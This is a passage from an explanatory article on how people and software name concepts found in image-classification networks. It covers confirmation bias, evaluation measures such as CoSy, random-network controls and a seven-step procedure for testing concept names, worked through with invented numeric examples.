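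The risk is greater when researchers ask directly whether an explanation matches what people expect. In a second study by Elisha and colleagues, participants rated sets of concepts from 1 to 10 for clarity, meaningfulness and how well they corresponded to their class, with averages of 8.3, 7.9 and 8.5 respectively. If a network recognised wolves by snow, an accurate set of concepts would include snow, and people might well rate its correspondence lower than that of a set containing only ears, fur and muzzles. A high correspondence score therefore means that the names suit the class, which can be true even if the explanation is wrong.

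### Automatic names

Fel and colleagues suggested in *CRAFT* that captioning software could help people understand the groups of crops by describing them. In the simplest version, the software writes a caption for each crop and a language model summarises what the captions have in common. This prevents an engineer's hopes for a particular network from influencing the name. But captioning models learn from captions that people wrote, and people usually mention the main object, so a model might describe the denim crops as "a man cutting wood" and never mention blue or denim. If the software is given only the strongest crops, it also lacks the same evidence as a human reader.

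CLIP-Dissect, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied to their concepts, uses images from more of the activation range. It runs the network on a set of probe images and records how strongly each activates the concept. CLIP then scores how well each word in a list matches each image. CLIP-Dissect chooses the word whose scores follow the concept's activations most closely.

The example below uses ordinary correlation as a simplified version of this comparison. The concept responds to padded fabric, and the scores are invented.

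| Probe image | Concept activation | CLIP score for "skiing" | CLIP score for "padding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skier in padded trousers | 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Another skier in padded trousers | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Empty snowfield | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Beach | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sleeping bag indoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Skier in a thin racing suit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With only the first four images, the correlation is 0.89 for "skiing" and 0.78 for "padding", so the software incorrectly assigns the name "skiing". With all six, the correlations are 0.13 and 0.85, and it correctly assigns "padding". The automatic name depends on the probe images, as human interpretations did in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

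CLIP-Dissect also returns a word even when none in its list fits. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used common English words to name six concepts from the misclassified basketball photograph. For four of these concepts, the paper also gives names that the researchers chose themselves.

| Researchers' name | CLIP-Dissect's name |
|---|---|
| Ball | Balls |
| Jersey | Jerseys |
| Person with shirt | Rugby |
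| Limbs | Flexible |

The first two pairs agree, but the others would lead an engineer to different conclusions. "Rugby" suggests that the network has confused three sports, while a "person with shirt" appears in photographs of almost any sport. Neither the software nor the researchers' judgement can settle which is right. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their concepts are well suited to automatic naming. They had also picked the best of the software's top three words for each concept, so their own idea of the right answer still influenced the result.

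### Biases in automatic names

ConEx depends even more on a language model, because it can only find concepts that the model lists. The candidates for "golden retriever" include "friendly expression", which reflects what people write about the breed and may have nothing to do with how a network recognises it. Elisha and colleagues warn that social biases in the language and image models could carry over into the explanations.

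ConEx's filters could add a second bias. ConEx keeps an attribute only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's images, which could exclude a rare cause of error, such as the astronaut's trousers. It also requires the attributes to cover enough of the object the class is named after. Snow behind a wolf would probably fail this test because it lies outside the object. The researchers suggest that using concepts aligned with human ideas may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. That would hinder an engineer who needs to find out whether the network relies on such a correlation.

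### Scoring a label

Researchers need a way to score automatically generated names that doesn't depend on whether the names sound right. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that gives the name to an image generator, runs the generated pictures through the network, and compares how strongly they activate the unit with how strongly a set of control images does. If a unit is named "ski pants" but generated pictures of ski pants activate it no more than the control images do, the name is probably wrong.

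A name that is too narrow can still pass this test. Suppose 100 images in a collection of 1,000 show padded fabric, and the concept is active on exactly those 100. Ski pants appear in 20 of them, and 500 images in the whole collection show fabric of some kind.

| Name | Share of matching images that activate the concept | Share of activating images that match the name |
|---|---|---|
| "Ski pants" | 100% | 20% |
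| "Padded fabric" | 100% | 100% |
| "Fabric" | 20% | 100% |

CoSy measures something similar to the first column, because it starts with pictures that match the name and checks whether they activate the unit. It should detect that "fabric" is too broad, but it would score "ski pants" as highly as the correct name. A measure that uses only the second column would instead score "fabric" as highly as the correct name. The harmonic mean of the two shares is 1 for "padded fabric" and 0.33 for each of the others, so the correct name scores highest.

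Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether existing measures can detect such errors. They corrupted a concept's labels, either by removing them from images that show the concept or by adding them to images that don't. A good measure should then give a worse score. The scores from many common measures hardly changed, so these measures could also give a good score to a name that was far too broad or too narrow.

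Even a sound measure requires labels showing which images match a name. People can label the images by hand, but for a large vocabulary researchers often rely on a model such as CLIP. If CLIP both proposes and scores the names, its mistakes can affect both steps. For example, if CLIP associates padded trousers with "skiing" regardless of the setting, it may suggest that word and then count every picture of padded trousers as support for it. CoSy has a similar problem, because its image generator will often add snow when prompted for "ski pants", and a unit that responds only to snow could then seem to match that name.

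### Do expectations change the name?

No published experiment appears to have given readers different expectations, shown them the same concept pictures, and compared the names they chose. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of confirmation bias in naming.

Some studies come close to testing how people's expectations affect their interpretation of a network's concepts. Adebayo and colleagues warned only some participants, but asked whether they would recommend the network, not how they interpreted its concepts. In the survey for *FaCT*, the researchers varied the maps but not participants' expectations. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) altered a network that explains its classifications with example images, so that it classified birds by comparing them with pictures of cars, with 85% accuracy. They warn that visual confirmation bias may hide how little people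 understand networks of this kind.

In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could show two groups the same crops of padded trousers on snow, after telling one group that the network tends to rely on objects and the other that it tends to rely on backgrounds. Suppose 65% of the first group and 50% of the second would name the trousers. If each person named one concept, the experiment would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study for *ConEx* had 58 participants in total and the one for *FaCT* had 38, but an experiment could use fewer people if each named many concepts.

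A difference between the groups would show that expectations matter, but not that the readers were biased, because it is reasonable to use other information about the network when crops fit two names equally well. The researchers would also need to show readers evidence against one of the names, such as strongly activating crops of padded trousers indoors. Readers who expected a background and still wrote "snow" would be holding on to their expectation despite the evidence.

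The same experiment could test the claim that MACO's synthetic pictures reduce confirmation bias. Half of each group would see a synthetic picture beside the crops. If the claim is right, the names the two groups choose should differ less among people who saw the synthetic picture than among people who saw only the crops.

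## Testing a reading before relying on it

An engineer can test a concept's name by finding images for which that name and a plausible alternative lead to different predictions about the activations, then measuring the activations to see which prediction is right. The predictions need to be made first, because someone who has already seen the activations can explain almost any result.

### Seven steps

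1. Write down the expected concepts before looking at any pictures. After seeing the crops, it is easy to believe that one expected them all along. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, found that people interpreted charts more accurately if they first stated what they expected to see.

2. Ask people who know neither the class nor the hypothesis to name the concept. Someone who has read the word "shovel" will look for snow and winter clothes. *HIVE* withheld class names from its participants for a similar reason. The person who wrote down the expectations shouldn't be one of the namers.

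3. List rival names. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) grades hypotheses by how clearly evidence could refute them. Its weakest example is the claim that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of how a network functions, which no result could contradict. "This concept is about skiing" has the same fault. A strong hypothesis comes with an alternative and a specific prediction for each. Disagreements between the namers are a good source of rivals.

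4. Choose new images on which the rivals disagree. The student in Wason's experiment tested triples that fitted both her guess and the real rule, so she learned nothing from them. Whoever chooses the images shouldn't know their activations.

5. Record a prediction for each image before measuring its activation, along with the score that will count as failure and the rules for discarding data. For the experiment with synthetic images by Sixt and colleagues, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), the researchers filled in a form before collecting any data. It stated their hypotheses and said they would exclude people who skipped the tutorial videos or failed a comprehension test twice.

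6. Edit images to add or remove the named thing. Two photographs differ in many ways, but a careful edit changes only one. Removing the thing shows whether the concept needs it, and adding it elsewhere shows whether it is enough by itself.

7. Report every concept tested, including those whose names failed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that one automatic naming method gave no description for about 10 units of a ResNet and 20 of a vision transformer on the first run, so the researchers ran it again. Without such details, readers can't tell how much selection lies behind a list of successful names.

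Software can do some of this testing. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA, an agent that looks at a concept's strongest images, generates or edits pictures, and measures how strongly each one activates the concept. After 25 rounds, it has to give its conclusion. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) also uses generated and edited images to test what a vision model relies on. *AnyBottle* instructs the agent to update its hypotheses after seeing results and to stop when it is confident. Wason's participants also stopped when they were confident, and most of them were wrong. A user could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to state a rival name for the concept and a prediction before each edit.

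### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. CRAFT has found a concept for "shovel" whose strongest crops all show skiers' black padded trousers against snow. Some namers write "ski pants" and others write "dark cloth on snow".

A tester collects 40 pairs of new photographs. One photograph in each pair shows ski pants that are neither dark nor on snow, such as orange ones on a hanger. The other shows dark cloth on snow that isn't ski pants, such as a black blanket. A reader who has studied the crops and believes the concept represents ski pants predicts that the photograph of ski pants will activate it more in every pair. The prediction is correct for 29 of the 40 pairs.

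If each prediction had an even chance of being right, the probability of at least 29 correct would be

Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰, summed from k = 29 to 40,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k predictions are correct. The result is about 0.0032, or 1 in 311. This seems to be good evidence for "ski pants".

But suppose the tester gives the same pairs to people who have seen no pictures of the concept and asks which photograph the network favours. If they are right 83% of the time, as people without pictures were in the pilot study by Fel and colleagues, they will average about 33 correct answers. This could happen if the ski pants usually fill the frame while the dark cloth is a small patch, because people tend to choose the larger object. The reader's 29 would then be no evidence that the crops had taught them anything, and "large object" would predict the activations better than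 "ski pants".

| Accuracy without pictures | Chance of 29 or more correct at that accuracy | Score needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 26 of 40 |
| 60% | 7.1% | 30 of 40 |
| 83% | 97% | 38 of 40 |

The middle row uses the accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues measured in their covered-patch test when participants saw no reference pictures. Against that baseline, 29 correct answers would not be statistically significant. The tester therefore needs a control group that judges the same 40 pairs without reference pictures, and should match the sizes of the objects if that group does well.

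The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester made four versions of each of ten pairs, and all four always gave the same result, there would be only ten independent results. Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time.

### Editing one thing at a time

The two photographs in each pair differ in garment, colour and background, so a good score for "ski pants" doesn't show that colour and snow are irrelevant. To separate these three features, the tester edits a photograph with an activation of 8, which shows black ski pants on snow.

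| Edit | Expected if "ski pants" is right | Expected if "dark cloth on snow" is right | Measured activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the trousers orange | About 8 | Much lower | 7.5 |
| Replace the snow with a wooden floor | About 8 | Much lower | 4 |
| Replace the trousers with a black blanket | Much lower | About 8 | 2 |
| Repaint the sky in the same colours | About 8 | About 8 | 7.8 |

The results for the orange trousers and the blanket favour "ski pants", but neither name fully explains why removing the snow halves the activation. "Ski pants, especially on snow" fits better. However, the tester chose this name after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on a new set of images.

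Repainting the sky controls for the effect of editing the image. If it had lowered the activation to 5, the drop to 4 without snow would be weak evidence that snow matters, because traces left by the editing software could explain most of the drop.

The tester could also generate new images from the name. *CoSy* compared generated images with photographs for units that stand for whole classes, using 50 classes per network and 50 generated images per class. The generated images activated these units about as strongly as the photographs did, with slightly higher medians. This is reassuring, but the comparison did not cover inner directions such as CRAFT's concepts. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar test to neurons in monkeys' visual systems. The researchers generate images from a neuron's description and check whether its response changes in the predicted direction, with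 random images as a control.

Even if every proposed name fails testing, the concept may still have a clear meaning. *Letting the neural code speak* points out that some neurons that seemed uninterpretable showed clear preferences once researchers used more varied images.

### Testing 25 concepts

If a class has 25 concepts and all of their names are worthless, testing each name at the 5% level would still pass an average of 1.25 of them by luck. The chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

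A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.2% for 25 concepts. The 29 correct answers had a probability of 0.32% under guessing, so they no longer count as significant, while 30 would (0.11%). Someone who hears only about the "ski pants" result can't know which threshold applies, so the report must include the failures. Trying several names for each concept also adds to the number of tests.

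### Comparing with a null case

A null case is a comparison in which the tester knows the claimed effect is absent. The no-picture control is one, because its participants can't have learned anything from pictures. Other null cases replace the name, the concept's direction or the network.

The easiest test is to shuffle the names. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reassigned its descriptions at random among a language model's features. With CRAFT, a tester could give the name "ski pants" to a different concept and score it on the same pairs. If the name scored almost as well for that concept, the images would not be a strict enough test of the name.

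Another option is to replace the concept's direction with a random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared normally trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed either the directions or the activation patterns to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained ones scored 0.90. On a test that changed the network's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of the four found only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. An extraction method can therefore produce concepts that are easy to name and that reconstruct the activations fairly well, yet miss most of the true features.

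A tester can also use random directions to run a lineup, a test that Koonchanok and colleagues describe for charts. The tester hides the crops of the real concept among 19 groups of crops from random directions and asks a newcomer which group stands out. A random guess would be right 5% of the time. The decoys have to be believable, because if they are obviously jumbled, the newcomer will pick out the real group even if its crops share only a colour.

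### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict emotional situations, because it did not correct for the large number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which should be reported with its uncertainty and compared with explicit alternatives. The researcher has to specify which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors.

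On this view, the main difficulty is that several explanations often fit the same data equally well, as with the two CRAFT banks that described the same crops as either objects or scenes. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, so Méloux and colleagues recommend asking questions that distinguish the candidates. Choosing images on which rival names disagree serves the same purpose. If both "ski pants" and "padded fabric" pass a test, the tester should report both instead of picking the more familiar one.

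Their simplest safeguard is to repeat the analysis on copies of the network with random weights. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

They tried this on BERT, a language model, by training simple classifiers on each layer's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 20 random copies. The middle layers were distinguishable when the task was to identify parts of speech.

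The result for film reviews is weaker than it sounds because the test used only 20 random copies. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 4.8%, and a layer fails if even one random copy matches it. The later layers tended to do better than the random copies, and a larger set might have shown a difference. Testing 25 concepts at a significance level of 0.2% would require at least 499 random copies, which may be feasible with an automatic score but not with human readers.

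Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of trained and random language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe a sample of the features, then tested how well it could use the descriptions to recognise where each feature was active. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. In a control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

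A good score for a random network may be accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve patterns already in their input, and that the autoencoders may describe those patterns correctly. The features they found in random networks were simpler, often responding to only one or a few words, whereas those in trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. CRAFT gave a similar result on a vision network with random weights, where the concepts mainly reflected colours. Someone could correctly name such a concept "blue", but the name would give no information about what the network had learned.

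A random-network comparison tests whether a concept depends on training. It can't show whether the concept should be called "ski pants" or "padded fabric", since a concept that fits either name could easily beat every random copy. Méloux and colleagues call removing false findings that don't depend on training "a very low bar".

### Has anyone shown that these steps reduce bias?

The most relevant experiments on reducing bias come from research on charts. Koonchanok and colleagues asked 80 people about 16 relationships, such as the one between programmers' income and their free time. Half the participants first adjusted a line to show the relationship they expected. Everyone then saw a scatterplot, sometimes of a misleading sample, and described what they thought the true relationship was.

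| | Expectation stated first | No expectation stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 54% | 44.5% |
| Claimed relationships that were false | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Average time | 53.7 minutes | 53.1 minutes |

Stating an expectation first improved accuracy and took almost no extra time, but it didn't help more with misleading samples than with accurate ones. People also showed signs of anchoring, or holding on to their first belief. Those who had stated an expectation were less willing to trust the large samples, which were the most reliable. In a second experiment, all 120 participants stated their expectations first, and a randomly chosen third saw the points that conflicted with their expectation marked in red. This group was not significantly more accurate than the group that saw ordinary scatterplots. Showing readers evidence against the name they gave a concept may therefore not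 be enough unless they have agreed beforehand what would make them abandon that name.

The benefit may not transfer well to concept pictures, because expectations in this experiment were usually accurate. Koonchanok and colleagues chose the "true" relationships to match the average beliefs of 40 other people, so anyone who gave more weight to common sense would tend to do better. But engineers study concepts partly to find shortcuts that nobody expected, and recalling what a sensible network would do could then mislead them. This is another reason to have one person write the expectations and others name the concepts.

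Lin, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos*. They showed 87 students either finished bar charts or videos of a hand drawing them. The video group answered 51.1% of questions correctly and the other group 44.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.204). For charts on gun bans and vaccination, topics on which the students were likely to have prior beliefs, the videos doubled the odds of a correct answer (p = 0.042). However, the evidence that the videos helped more with these charts than with neutral ones was inconclusive (p = 0.084).

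This remedy has no obvious counterpart for concept pictures. A bar chart has a correct reading that a careful viewer can work out, but crops of skiers may fit several names equally well no matter how slowly someone studies them. Revealing the crops one at a time might encourage people to consider more names, though the bar chart experiment offers little evidence for that.

A better test of any remedy would use cases where readers' expectations are wrong. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) includes poor-quality language models for this purpose, because their predictions often differ from what people expect. For concept pictures, researchers could train a network to recognise shovels by a hospital tag or a striped border, then test which steps help readers discover this.

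### What the steps cost

Neither chart study tested the steps after the first. Most of these steps follow from the logic of hypothesis testing, which is a good reason to use them but doesn't show how much they change readers' conclusions.

| Step | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Write down expectations | A few minutes | Tested with scatterplots |
| Use namers who don't know the class | About four hours of work in total, for ten people spending a minute on each of 25 concepts | Reasonable: they can't be guided by the class name |
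| List rival names | A few minutes per concept | Reasonable: evidence for a name depends on the alternatives |
| Choose images that separate the names | Possibly hours of searching per concept | Reasonable: other images can't decide between the names |
| Record predictions | A few minutes, and less freedom later | Partly indirect: Koonchanok and colleagues cite a link between preregistration and more reports of null results |
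| Edit images | Editing software, checking and control edits | Reasonable: a clean edit isolates one cause |
| Report failures | A longer report with less impressive results | Reasonable: readers need the number of tests |

The no-picture control is fairly cheap. Fel and colleagues paid each participant in their MACO study $1.40 for 57 trials, which took about seven minutes. At that rate, having 30 people judge 40 pairs for each of 25 concepts would cost about $740, excluding recruitment fees.

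An engineer with less time can commit in advance to testing only the three concepts with the highest importance scores. This lowers the threshold for each concept from 30 correct answers out of 40 to 28, assuming that people without pictures do no better than chance. Choosing images that separate the names probably takes the most time, but it is also the hardest step to leave out.
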